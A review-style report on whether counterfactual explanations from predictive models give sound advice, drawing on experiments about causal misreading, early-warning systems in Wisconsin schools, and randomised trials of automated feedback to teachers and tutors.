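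Class discussion raises most of the same problems, since students also react to one another and to the teacher. Tutoring on an online platform is more promising because it produces thousands of records like those Vanacore and colleagues used, though hidden confounders are still possible.

Partial knowledge can still improve the advice. A trainer who can't draw the whole graph may know that some features are only signs of how things are going, and can remove them from the possible suggestions, along with any talk that began only after the delay. This screens out gaming but doesn't correct for confounding, so the harmful advice to keep quiet in the invented hospital would still have passed. Talk there was a cause of finishing on time, but the model had the direction of the effect wrong.

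A trainer could also borrow the strict rule from Li and colleagues. Several experienced surgeons and nurses could each sketch what they think causes what, and the system would show only suggestions that help in every sketch. It would leave out "chat less" if even one of them thought the chatter was only a symptom. The system would show nothing much of the time, and it would still be wrong whenever all the experts shared a mistake.

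The most useful addition may be records of the same teams before and after they follow a suggestion. Plečko and colleagues show how to learn the effects of advice from such paired records, even when circumstances change between the two attempts, though they still assume no hidden confounders. Some surgical teams would have to go without the suggestion for comparison, because a team that repeats an operation will probably do better the second time anyway.

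## Do people take the suggestion for a cause, and can a warning stop them?

Suppose a surgical trainee reads that the model would have predicted a higher rating if the team had chatted less, and concludes that the chatter did harm. This is a causal misreading, which means mistaking a statement about a model's prediction for one about what causes the outcome. The chatter may have done harm, but the trainee can't know that from the model, because an inexperienced leader could have caused both the chatter and the poor work.

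### Why people hear a cause in "if only"

The trainee is using a rule that works well in everyday life. When a friend says the cake wouldn't have burned if you had set the timer, they mean that it burned because you didn't set it, and they are probably right.

Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, reviews experiments on how such alternatives affect people's judgements of cause. In one, a runner takes a legal painkiller, feels tired as a side effect and loses a race by milliseconds. People thought the painkiller had a strong causal role if they knew she could have taken another one without side effects, and a weaker role if the other one would have made her just as tired, even though the rest of the story was the same.

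People also seem to imagine alternatives without being prompted. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes experiments with animations in which ball A hits ball B, which may then roll through a gate. One group judged whether A had caused B to go through, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A related experiment tracked people's eye movements. When people were asked about causes, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements ended near the path B would have taken without A, compared with 8 per cent when they were asked only where B ended up.

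A counterfactual explanation gives the reader a ready-made alternative to what happened. It also tends to name the kind of event that people themselves pick when they think "if only". Byrne describes a friend who could win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head in 30 seconds. She chooses one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder problem and fails. People who completed "it wouldn't have happened if…" mostly mentioned her choice of envelope, which was under her control. When they completed "it happened because…", they mentioned the time limit or the lack of pen and paper as often as her choice. A team that reads "if only the leader had sounded calmer" may similarly think more about the leader's voice and less about how hard the operation was.

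Specialists make similar mistakes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists unsupported claims from published papers that used feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to a prediction. One is that a feature with a higher score is more important "for the underlying phenomenon". *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) states that counterfactual explanations "provide causal inferences in AI systems". This is defensible if it refers only to the system, because changing the input does change the output. But the review also presents counterfactual methods as a way to find causal relationships in patients. Researchers in causal inference and in explainable AI both talk about counterfactuals but use them differently, as *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains, which adds to the confusion.

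### Office plants and higher salaries

The most direct test of causal misreading comes from Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors:

- having an advanced degree;
- working in the public or private sector;
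- hours of sleep;
- owning a smart watch;
- owning an office plant;
- getting expensive haircuts;
- wearing expensive clothes;
- skiing several times a year;
- renting a penthouse.

Tešić and Hahn chose some factors that plausibly raise a salary, such as the degree, and some that seem irrelevant, such as the plant. Others, such as the penthouse, are more likely to result from a high salary.

They randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group of 30 read only that the factors were related to salary. A second group of 31 read that an AI system used the factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 read the same and also got a counterfactual explanation for each factor. The explanation for the plant was that if Tom had owned one, the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

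Tešić and Hahn asked everyone two main questions about each factor, both answered on a scale from 0 to 100. The first was whether they would expect people with the factor, such as plant owners, to have higher salaries, which measured how well they thought the factor predicted salary. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom act on the factor in the hope of raising his salary, which was used as a measure of causal belief. Tešić and Hahn also asked how confident people were in their expectations.

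The explanations made people more willing to recommend the action. People who saw them gave higher ratings than both other groups, which did not differ detectably from each other. But they did not consider the factors better predictors of salary than people who saw only the AI's prediction did. So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would work, not just how strongly they thought the factors and salary were correlated.

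The increase varied by factor. The three groups' recommendations did not differ significantly for the degree and the sector, perhaps because people already believed that these affect salary and had little room to raise their ratings. The groups did differ on the other seven factors taken together, so the explanations had most effect where a causal reading was least justified. A clear voice in an operating theatre, like the expensive clothes, could be a sign that things are going well but do little to make them go well.

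The effect was small. The group people were in accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in their answers (η² = 0.03). Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to detect an effect of that size reliably. The result would be weak evidence by itself, but they found it again in a second experiment with 271 people.

### Adding a warning

The second experiment used the same three groups but showed half of each group a note, making six groups of about 45. The control group's note was about correlation in general. The note for people who saw explanations began "AI systems learn correlations in data" and said that a factor can be associated with a higher salary without causing it. It added that the explanations were also about correlations and "not about which factors are actually causing higher salary". The note appeared on its own page, and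 participants saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

Among people who saw explanations, those who also saw the note gave lower recommendation ratings than those who didn't. Their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the AI's prediction. The note had no detectable effect on how well people thought the factors predicted salary. This is a good result because a hospital would want trainees to stop overinterpreting the model without dismissing all its predictions.

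However, the comparison is with people who had seen a prediction, and in this experiment, unlike the first, the prediction alone also affected recommendations. The note therefore seems to have removed the explanation's added effect, but the prediction may still have influenced what people advised.

The note also lowered recommendations for almost all the factors. It gave no information about which of them affect salary, so it could only make people more cautious in general. In a hospital, a warning like this could put people off good suggestions as well as bad ones.

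There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these experiments:

- The participants were members of the public advising a friend who didn't exist, and nothing depended on their answers.
- A recommendation is only indirect evidence of what somebody believes about causes. A person might suggest an office plant because it is cheap and can't do much harm.
- The note came close to telling participants which answer the researchers considered correct, and the reminder appeared just before the questions. Neither experiment tested whether the effect lasts until the next day.
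- Each explanation named a single factor, whereas a suggestion to a team may combine several.

Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to affect people at least as much on topics they know less about, because their own beliefs about those topics are weaker. If so, a trainee would be more at risk than a senior surgeon, but nobody seems to have tested this in surgery.

The experiments probably understate the problem in one respect. Every explanation mentioned that the AI system "would have predicted" a higher salary, and people still became more willing to recommend the action. When De Luca and colleagues translated their changes to the surgical record into advice such as "respond more promptly", the advice no longer mentioned the model.

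### Is the suggested change also the main reason?

People can also misread a counterfactual explanation in a way unrelated to causes in the world. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations, one at a time, of why an applicant called Alex had scored 31: a counterfactual explanation; feature importance, which shows how much each feature contributed to the score; and response curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

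For each explanation, participants answered four questions: which features had affected the score most, whether a given feature had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach 50. The counterfactual explanation answers only the last question, and all nine participants understood that part. But seven also took the features it named to be the most important. Four inferred from the direction of a change whether the current value had helped or hurt. One assumed that going further in the same direction would keep helping, a mistake that Günther and colleagues' explanation cards are meant to prevent.

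A counterfactual explanation may not name the most important features. Suppose Alex has a credit score of 31 and needs 50. Missed payments lowered the score by 40 points, and a high card balance lowered it by 20. The missed payments will stay on record for years, but Alex could pay off the balance tomorrow and reach 51. The explanation therefore names the balance, even though the missed payments lowered the score twice as much. Similarly, a search may suggest less chatter because deleting a few communication links is a small edit, even if something harder to change did more to lower the predicted rating.

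Together, the two misreadings would be especially damaging in a debriefing. People told that "the model would have predicted a higher rating with less chatter" would conclude that the chatter was the main thing that went wrong, and would blame whoever was chatting.

Xuan and colleagues then showed participants all three explanations together on a dashboard. It contained the right answer to every question but did not reliably correct the mistakes. Participants tended to choose one explanation they found intuitive and use it for everything. If another explanation seemed to agree, they took that as confirmation, and if it didn't, they sometimes ignored it. An ordinary chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation, but never told participants that their original reading was wrong, didn't reliably help either. One participant read about feature importance and still believed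 that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

### Correcting people in conversation

Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot to do this. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. The experiment covered feature importance and response curves but not counterfactual explanations, so it is only indirect evidence about counterfactuals.

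Each participant saw one type of explanation in one of three conditions. Some had just the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Others could also talk to a limited version of the chatbot, which explained why a question was out of reach but offered nothing else. The rest had the full version. People with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everybody then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without any chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people got those six right:

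| Condition | Feature importance | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains the limit | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explains the limit and shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The conversations seem to have improved people's understanding, rather than just leading them to answer "cannot tell" more often. Doing that would have raised their scores on these questions but lowered them on the other four, which the explanation did answer, and people got better at those too. For feature importance, accuracy on those four rose from 67.6 per cent with the note to about 80 per cent with either chatbot.

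A short note on what an explanation shows wasn't enough to teach people what it doesn't show. Even with the full chatbot, people got more than a third of the out-of-reach questions wrong minutes after a conversation designed to prevent such mistakes. The conversations averaged about seven minutes, which may be acceptable in training but is far too long during an operation.

Warnings may be difficult because people want to know what to do, and if an explanation doesn't tell them, they tend to work out an answer from it anyway. Xuan and colleagues used a language model to classify the participants' questions in the chatbot logs, and it classified 77.5 per cent as going beyond what the on-screen explanation could answer. For feature importance explanations, the most common of these questions was what the applicant could do to get a better score.

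### Would "because" be safer than "if"?

A system could avoid "if only" and state its reasons with "because". *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two wordings in four experiments. Participants studied 16 decisions, each with an explanation, by an app that judged either whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving or whether chemicals were safe to handle. A counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal explanation that she was under the limit because she drank little.

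In the first experiment, 177 people then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. Counterfactual explanations didn't make their predictions any more accurate than causal ones did, even though people had rated the counterfactual ones as more helpful. Accuracy averaged 66 per cent for alcohol and 56 per cent for chemicals, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Byrne reports that other studies also find higher ratings for counterfactual explanations without a matching gain in understanding. So a trainee who says a suggestion was helpful may not understand any better because of it.

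In the second experiment, 173 people instead decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations agreed with the app more often overall. They did better than people who had seen causal explanations when the right answer was "safe", but worse when it was "unsafe". Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more impact if it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual explanation mentions the bad outcome when things went well, and a causal one mentions it when they went badly. Advice to a struggling team usually describes how things could have gone better, so it has the less effective form.

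In their last two experiments, Celar and Byrne made the apps' decisions wrong in every case. People agreed with these decisions less often, and found the explanations less helpful, when the subject was alcohol than when it was chemicals. They know roughly what ten drinks do to a driver, but most don't know what makes a chemical safe. Familiarity with the subject therefore offers some protection against obviously wrong advice, though probably less against a plausible mistake such as "talk less and you will finish sooner".

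Counterfactual wording may also be more persuasive. Byrne describes experiments by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. When an AI system recommended the option participants had not chosen, only a fifth to a quarter switched. When it added that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse with their own choice, between a third and nearly a half switched. Telling them that previous outcomes had been good because of the recommended choice did not seem to have this effect.

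People may have been right to switch, because the explanation gave them information about past results. A counterfactual explanation for a surgical team contains no such information, but people may still find it persuasive if they think it does.

Neither Celar and Byrne nor Dai and colleagues measured whether people formed false beliefs about causes. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compares the two types of explanation for smart homes and offices, and measures which one people prefer and how clear and useful they find each. Changing "if" to "because" would hardly solve the problem, since "your rating was low because you chatted" is an explicit causal claim.

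### Showing a range or letting people experiment

A counterfactual explanation usually gives one value for each feature, such as a balance of $14,000, but it can give a range instead, like the limits on an explanation card. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested both versions with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group got no explanation, and the other three got feature importance, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges.

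When people saw the AI's prediction and an explanation, only the group with ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The single-value group also did somewhat better, but the difference could be due to chance. The groups with different types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are superior. When people later had to estimate the price and guess the AI's prediction without help, no group did better than the others. The ranges may have helped people use a prediction in front of them without teaching them how the model works.

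In the last part, participants chose for each house whether to estimate the price themselves or let the AI do it. People who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than people who had seen no explanations, at least when they had full information about the house. This was probably sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they could not test whether people would also rely on a bad model. They also did not ask about causes. A range can accurately describe how far a suggestion holds in the model and still make people more willing to follow a suggestion that has no effect on the real outcome.

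Letting people experiment with the explanations doesn't seem to be a simple solution either. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026), 64 non-experts explored a model through counterfactual explanations. Some could exclude features and set how much each one counted in the search, while others had settings that were fixed or varied at random. The groups did not differ in how well they understood the model. Those who controlled the settings found the task the most demanding and frustrating, and those with fixed settings were the most likely to think they understood the model.

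### Teachers, doctors and managers

Very little evidence comes from the people who would use this advice. Celar and Byrne cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations for AI, fewer than a fifth of which tested how users understood the explanations. Most of the experiments above recruited members of the public online.

*Beyond Scores* (2026) is a rare study of teachers, though its participants were still in training. They used a system that estimates how well a student has mastered a topic. A trainee could enter a different estimate and see what answers the system would then expect from that student. One trainee had put a student's mastery at 30 per cent, but the system predicted that a student at that level would get everything wrong, which made the trainee question their own judgement. The trainee may have been right to do so, but the model could also have been wrong.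 Some trainees at first thought that entering their own figure changed the model's conclusion, when it only showed what would follow if the student's knowledge were different. The trainees also found the function useful for reflection, and one began to consider that a wrong answer doesn't always come from a misunderstanding. The study doesn't show how teachers would react to advice about their own behaviour.

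The evidence on clinicians concerns explanations other than counterfactuals. *Fool Me Once* (2024) tested explanations in words and highlighted images with clinical experts in a simulated decision-support task. The explanations in words led to severe overreliance on the AI, although they could help when combined with the images. Suggestions to surgical teams are also in words, so medical training may not stop readers from being persuaded by how a suggestion is worded. However, accepting a wrong diagnosis because its explanation sounds good is a different mistake from misreading a counterfactual.

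There seems to be no comparable experiment on managers, or on surgical teams reading advice about their own conversations. Technical training does not reliably protect people, since a study by Kaur and colleagues, cited by Xuan and colleagues, found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists.

### What a warning leaves in place

A clear warning can probably remove much of the causal belief that an explanation adds, at least for a few minutes, but not what people believed before. Many surgeons presumably already think that chatter distracts a team, so they will see a suggestion to chat less as confirmation. They can accept that correlation isn't causation and still feel that the suggestion reflects a real effect in this case.

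The warning also leaves people without an answer to the question they care about. Xuan and colleagues got better results when their chatbot added an explanation that answered the user's question. It could do this because all the questions were about the model, and a computer could work out the answers. If a trainee asks whether chatting less would have made the operation go better, a chatbot would have to cite a trial or say that nobody knows.

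A warning could be more specific than the one Tešić and Hahn tested. Xuan and colleagues draw on research into how people give up misconceptions, which finds that it helps to identify the mistake, explain why it is wrong and offer an alternative. For the surgical team, such a warning might read: "Inexperienced leaders may let a team chat more and also lose track of the operation. These recordings can't show whether the chatter itself does any harm." The trainer could then check how experienced the leader was. Nobody has tested a warning like this on surgical teams, and each suggestion would need its own.

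Even a good warning may not reach the people who act on the advice. A trainer may read both the suggestion and the warning, then tell the team to cut the off-topic talk. The team hears an instruction from an experienced colleague and doesn't learn that it came from a model or that it might not help.

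## What happened when classrooms acted on predictions and feedback?

Schools were acting on predictions about their students well before anyone used predictions to advise surgical teams. An early-warning system predicts which students are likely to fail or drop out, so that staff can help them in time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 52 per cent of respondents to an American government survey had one by the 2014–15 school year. Some newer systems also use counterfactual explanations to tell students what to change, but no study seems to have measured whether students learned more after following that advice. The best evidence comes from schools that acted on warnings without such advice, and from trials that gave teachers feedback on how they talk.

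### Advice to click more

Much of this research relies on clicks, because online courses record them automatically. *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (Cavus and Kuzilek, 2024) used records of 2,296 students on a course at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution. Its model used 42 weekly click counts, from four weeks before the course began to week 37, to predict whether a student would pass. A counterfactual explanation might therefore be that the model would have predicted a pass if the student had clicked more in week two, but by the time the model has all its data, the student can no longer change that week's clicks.

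Cavus and Kuzilek compared several methods of searching for counterfactual explanations. For the same students, one method produced 419 explanations and another 23,321, so a student could receive dozens of different suggestions. They scored the explanations on criteria such as whether the prediction changed as intended, how small the change to the student's record was, how few features changed and how realistic the altered record was.

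A suggestion could do well on all of these even if extra clicks did not improve learning. Cavus and Kuzilek leave the effect on students' results to future research.

Other systems use features that sound more like study habits. Those in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) include how long a student waits before watching a lecture and how concentrated the student's activity is in one hour of the day. A language model then turns the counterfactual explanation into feedback. For *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), 114 people rated this kind of feedback for qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness, but the six students it described were simulated.

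Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, try to make the advice more practical. They predict the result of a student's next assessment one or two weeks before it is due, then look for the plan π that solves this problem:

minimise c(π), subject to f(x ⊕ π) ≥ τ.

Here c is the effort plan π takes, x is the student's record, x ⊕ π is the record after the plan, f is the predicted chance of passing and τ is the target. A plan can include up to three more clicks on quizzes, up to five more on course pages, a support session or a preparatory activity. A separate check rejects plans that can't be finished before the deadline or take too much effort.

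Suppose a student's predicted chance is 50 per cent and the target is 60. The main model is a logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of the features and converts the total s into a probability, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A total of 0 gives 50 per cent. If each quiz click adds 0.15, three clicks bring the total to 0.45 and the prediction to 61 per cent, so the system can recommend reviewing quizzes. But a student who opened a quiz three times without reading a question would raise the prediction as much as one who worked through it. Le and colleagues tested the system only on past records and say they don't claim it improves students' results.

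*KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses students' answers instead of clicks. Its model estimates from a student's past answers whether the student will get the next question on a topic right. In the paper's example, the predicted chance for decimal division is 34 per cent. The system looks for earlier wrong answers that would have changed the prediction if they had been right, then arranges those topics into a study plan. It succeeded in 93 per cent of cases, but on average it had to change about 50 past answers, a quarter of the student's record. Two older methods also changed 35 to 41 right answers to wrong ones, which would make little sense as study advice.

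A student can't go back and get last month's questions right. Practising those topics now is a different action, and the model's prediction doesn't show what effect it would have, although Kim and colleagues call counterfactual explanations "inherently causal". The practice may still be sensible, because it resembles mastery learning, in which students clear up misunderstandings before moving on. That reason comes from research on teaching and doesn't depend on the counterfactual search.

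### Does opening the lecture notes raise a grade?

*DisCERN* (2021) includes a typical piece of advice based on records from the learning platform Moodle. The advice is that a student is likely to get a higher grade if they can "increase engagement with online course content", such as lecture notes.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 students are motivated and that 90 per cent of these get a high grade, whether or not they open the notes. Of the other 500, 40 per cent get a high grade, again regardless of the notes. Motivated students are more likely to open the notes often:

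| Students | Open the notes often | High grades among them | Rarely open the notes | High grades among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 400 | 360 | 100 | 90 |
| Less motivated | 100 | 40 | 400 | 160 |
| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

A model whose only input is whether a student opened the notes would predict that opening them raises the chance of a high grade from 50 to 80 per cent. Advice to open the notes would accurately reflect the model, but in this example following it would change nobody's grade. In reality, reading the notes probably helps somewhat, so the true effect may lie between zero and 30 percentage points.

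*Effectiveness of a Learning Analytics Dashboard for Increasing Student Engagement Levels* (Ramaswami, Susnjak and Mathrani, 2023) describes a study by Hellings and Haelermans (2022) that came close to testing whether making students more active raises their grades. Students got a weekly email with a link to a dashboard showing their progress and predicted grade. Those who used it became more active online, but the researchers found no effect on exam grades or course completion. The extra activity may have been too small to matter, but the result gives little support to the idea that activity by itself raises grades.

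Ramaswami and colleagues then tested their own dashboard, which gives students advice generated from counterfactuals. Students used the course materials significantly more just after looking at it, and said it motivated them. This is the closest anyone has come to testing counterfactual advice in education, but the researchers measured activity on the platform instead of learning. They justified this by noting that more active students tend to do better, but a test of the advice would need to check whether becoming more active improves a student's results.

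*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Explanations for Personalized Student Learning* (2023) makes the same objection to advice based on correlated features. It estimates from the data what causes what before searching for changes, which improves the advice if the estimated causes are right.

### Wisconsin's warnings

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and race, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. Schools received a list of students' names marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

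Perdomo and colleagues studied about 215,000 students who had received predictions in eighth grade, at around age 13, and whose later results were known. The system ranked them fairly well. About 97 per cent of the students it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. When a randomly chosen student who graduated on time was compared with one who didn't, the first had the better score about 80 per cent of the time.

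To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers could not simply compare students with different labels, because high-risk students were already less likely to graduate. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. A student got the high-risk label if the upper end of the range around their score, u, was below 0.785. Students at 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off probably comes from the label and whatever the school did about it. The quantity is

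τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u = 0.785],

where Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 if not, and τ now stands for the effect of the label.

Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have helped quite a lot, done nothing or done slight harm. A gain of 5 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it doesn't show what the label did for students at much higher risk.

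Checking whether a system's predictions came true is a poor way to judge whether it did any good, because an accurate warning can easily be useless. Suppose 100 students each have a 70 per cent chance of graduating. If the school meets each family and the meetings make no difference, about 30 students will fail to graduate on time, as the system predicted. If the school finds something that works for everybody, all 100 will graduate and the prediction will look badly wrong. Perdomo and colleagues say that a high-risk label ought to be a "self-negating prophecy" of this kind.

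Wisconsin's system identified high-risk students, and the state advised schools to look at them first and offered training. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools had no guidelines prescribing how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what help students received. Even if the risk label did raise graduation rates, Wisconsin would have trouble telling another state which kind of help to copy.

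Better predictions about individuals might not have achieved much more. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts. Among the 11 per cent of students ranked most at risk, 61 per cent of the first model's group graduated on time, as did 68 per cent of the second's. Suppose a form of help raises each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless they were already almost certain to graduate. Using either model to choose 4,400 of the 40,000 students in the test data would then produce about 220 extra graduates. The simpler model would miss some struggling students at good schools, but it would also identify whole schools to help, for example with smaller classes. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding help that works.

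A counterfactual explanation might not fill that gap, even though it identifies something to change. The system would search for whatever change lowers the predicted risk, and in Wisconsin that might well be the student's school district. If the system excluded the district, it would have to choose among individual features that were less predictive of graduation.

Early-warning systems elsewhere have done a little better in the short term. In a randomised trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, schools that adopted such a system had fewer chronically absent students after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grade averages, although *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the system also reduced course failures in the same trial. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

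### Trials of feedback on classroom talk

Feedback on how teachers talk has stronger evidence because researchers have tested it in several randomised trials. In *Can Automated Feedback Improve Teachers’ Uptake of Student Ideas?*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2023) focused on uptake, which means acknowledging what a student has said and building on it. If a student says they added 30 to 70, asking where the 70 came from shows much more uptake than answering "Okay". An automated system transcribed each lesson and counted the replies that showed uptake. Instructors could then see their count, good examples from their lesson and general tips.

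The trial took place in a five-week online programming course with 1,136 volunteer instructors. Everyone could find the feedback on the course website, but a random half also got weekly email reminders. Of the instructors who got reminders, 71.2 per cent looked at the feedback at least once, compared with 17.6 per cent of the others. The reminders increased uptake by 0.603 instances an hour, or 7 per cent. But they changed whether people looked for only 53.6 per cent of instructors, so the estimated effect of looking is larger:

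0.603 ÷ 0.536 ≈ 1.13 instances an hour, or 13 per cent.

This assumes that the emails affected teaching only by getting people to look at the feedback. The course had no final test, so the researchers measured how much of two optional assignments students completed. Completion of the first rose by 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance, and completion of the second hardly changed.

*Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* describes the group's later trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in ordinary classrooms in Utah. Teachers who received feedback asked 20 per cent more focusing questions, which ask students to explain their thinking, but nothing else about the teachers' talk changed. An earlier version, *Improving Teachers’ Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback*, mentions that teachers doubted the accuracy of the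 feedback, lacked the time to use it and worried about data security.

The largest recent trial, reported in *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026), also measured learning. It involved 1,030 volunteer tutors, most of them high-school students, who taught 7,443 learners in small online groups. The groups were preparing for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A random third of the tutors got no feedback. The rest got statistics on their own talk, excerpts from their sessions and suggestions written by a language model. For half of the tutors who got feedback, the learners also saw their combined share of the talking.

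| Measure | Without feedback | Difference with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Times an hour the tutor invited learners' ideas | 17.2 | +1.4 (8%) |
| Times an hour the tutor built on a learner's contribution | 5.9 | +0.5 (9%) |
| Times an hour learners expressed reasoning | 1.6 | +0.2 (15%) |
| Tutor's share of speaking time | 91.5% | No detectable change |
| Average practice test score | 0.652 | −0.007 (could be chance) |

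The gain in reasoning was smaller in practice than the percentage suggests. A whole group made about one extra reasoning statement in every four hours of tutoring, so it is not surprising that test scores didn't rise. The test result is precise enough to make a gain of even 0.01 unlikely. But the courses lasted only four weeks, and a technical error kept much of the feedback from reaching tutors in the second course. An earlier pilot on the same platform found better practice scores when both tutors and learners got feedback, but the larger trial did not.

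In interviews with 17 of the tutors, three independently said they had stopped asking whether there were any questions and started asking what questions people had. The researchers had put this advice into their instructions to the language model, so one can trace it from the instructions to the tutors' behaviour. The tutors found it harder to change their share of the talking, because they couldn't make anyone answer, even when they asked better questions. Showing learners their share of the talking did not change the conversation either.

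Other kinds of help have improved learning, at least in the short term. Demszky, Hicke and colleagues cite a trial by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which giving novice tutors suggestions during a session made their students 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. They also cite a trial by Worden and colleagues (2026) in which feedback written by a language model helped middle-school students who knew less mathematics, though the trial measured only short-term learning.

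### Choosing the practice before running the model

The talk systems also use models, but to detect whether a tutor built on a learner's idea. People have already decided that this is worth encouraging, so if the model makes a mistake, the tutor gets a wrong count but the advice is still reasonable. In a counterfactual search, the model also supplies the advice, so a chance pattern in its data can become an instruction.

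Demszky, Liu and colleagues chose uptake because many earlier studies had linked it to learning in different settings. Most of the evidence they cite is correlational, so confounders could contribute to the link. Good teachers may also do many other things well, and lively classes give them more ideas to build on. But a link found in many classrooms is less likely to be due to chance than one found in a single dataset, and teachers can explain why uptake might help students think.

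A practice chosen in advance is also easier to test. All the tutors in the 2026 trial worked on the same few practices, so the trial measured the effect of advice on those practices. A counterfactual search might tell one student to watch lectures sooner and another to click on more quizzes. A trial could show whether such a system helps on average, but it would need far more students to show which suggestions work.

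Even with these advantages, the 2026 trial changed how tutors talked but did not raise test scores. There is less reason to expect a gain from advice backed only by a model's prediction.

### Labels, low expectations and wasted effort

Most students whom Wisconsin's early warning system labelled high-risk graduated on time, but a teacher who saw the red label next to a student's name might have expected little of that student. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that the system may have wrongly given teachers a worse impression of students, especially students of colour. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that predicting who will drop out stigmatises students and reproduces injustice no matter how accurate the predictions are.

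The Wisconsin estimate covers every effect of the label, including any such harm. It was positive but uncertain, so it neither shows nor rules out serious damage from low expectations. Help from a counsellor could also have hidden some damage done in the classroom.

Students can also lose out by not getting the label. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among students with an actual 80 per cent chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 0.35 and non-white students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have helped white students first, even though both groups needed help equally. This is unfair to the non-white students if the label brings good help, but the white students are worse off if it mainly brings low expectations.

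Feedback can also lead students to put effort into whatever the system counts. A student who follows advice to click more may spend an evening opening pages instead of solving problems. Someone who works shifts may be unable to follow advice to study at a regular hour, and the advice could make them feel they are failing even when they are learning well.

The learners in the tutoring trial had a similar problem with the figure for their share of the talk. They typed many of their contributions, but the system counted words, so these short messages added little to the figure. One learner said the feedback put the group at about 1 per cent engagement while they were busy in the chat. Another checked the figure all the time and tried to speak more, but gave up because the figure depended on the whole group. He also said he would rather listen to the tutor.

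## What happens when a team is told to change how its members talk?

If a trainer asks a surgeon to stop joking, the nurse who used to joke back will change too, and so may the anaesthetist who was listening. Researchers call it interference when one person's behaviour or treatment affects another person's outcome. Many causal estimates assume there is no interference. That assumption is reasonable when patients take a pill in separate homes, but hardly ever when five people are working around an operating table.

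Take a team of three whose members behave in ways x₁, x₂ and x₃. The outcome depends on all of them, so we can write it as Y(x₁, x₂, x₃). Editing only the first person's part of the record, from x₁ to x₁′, amounts to asking about this difference:

Y(x₁′, x₂, x₃) − Y(x₁, x₂, x₃).

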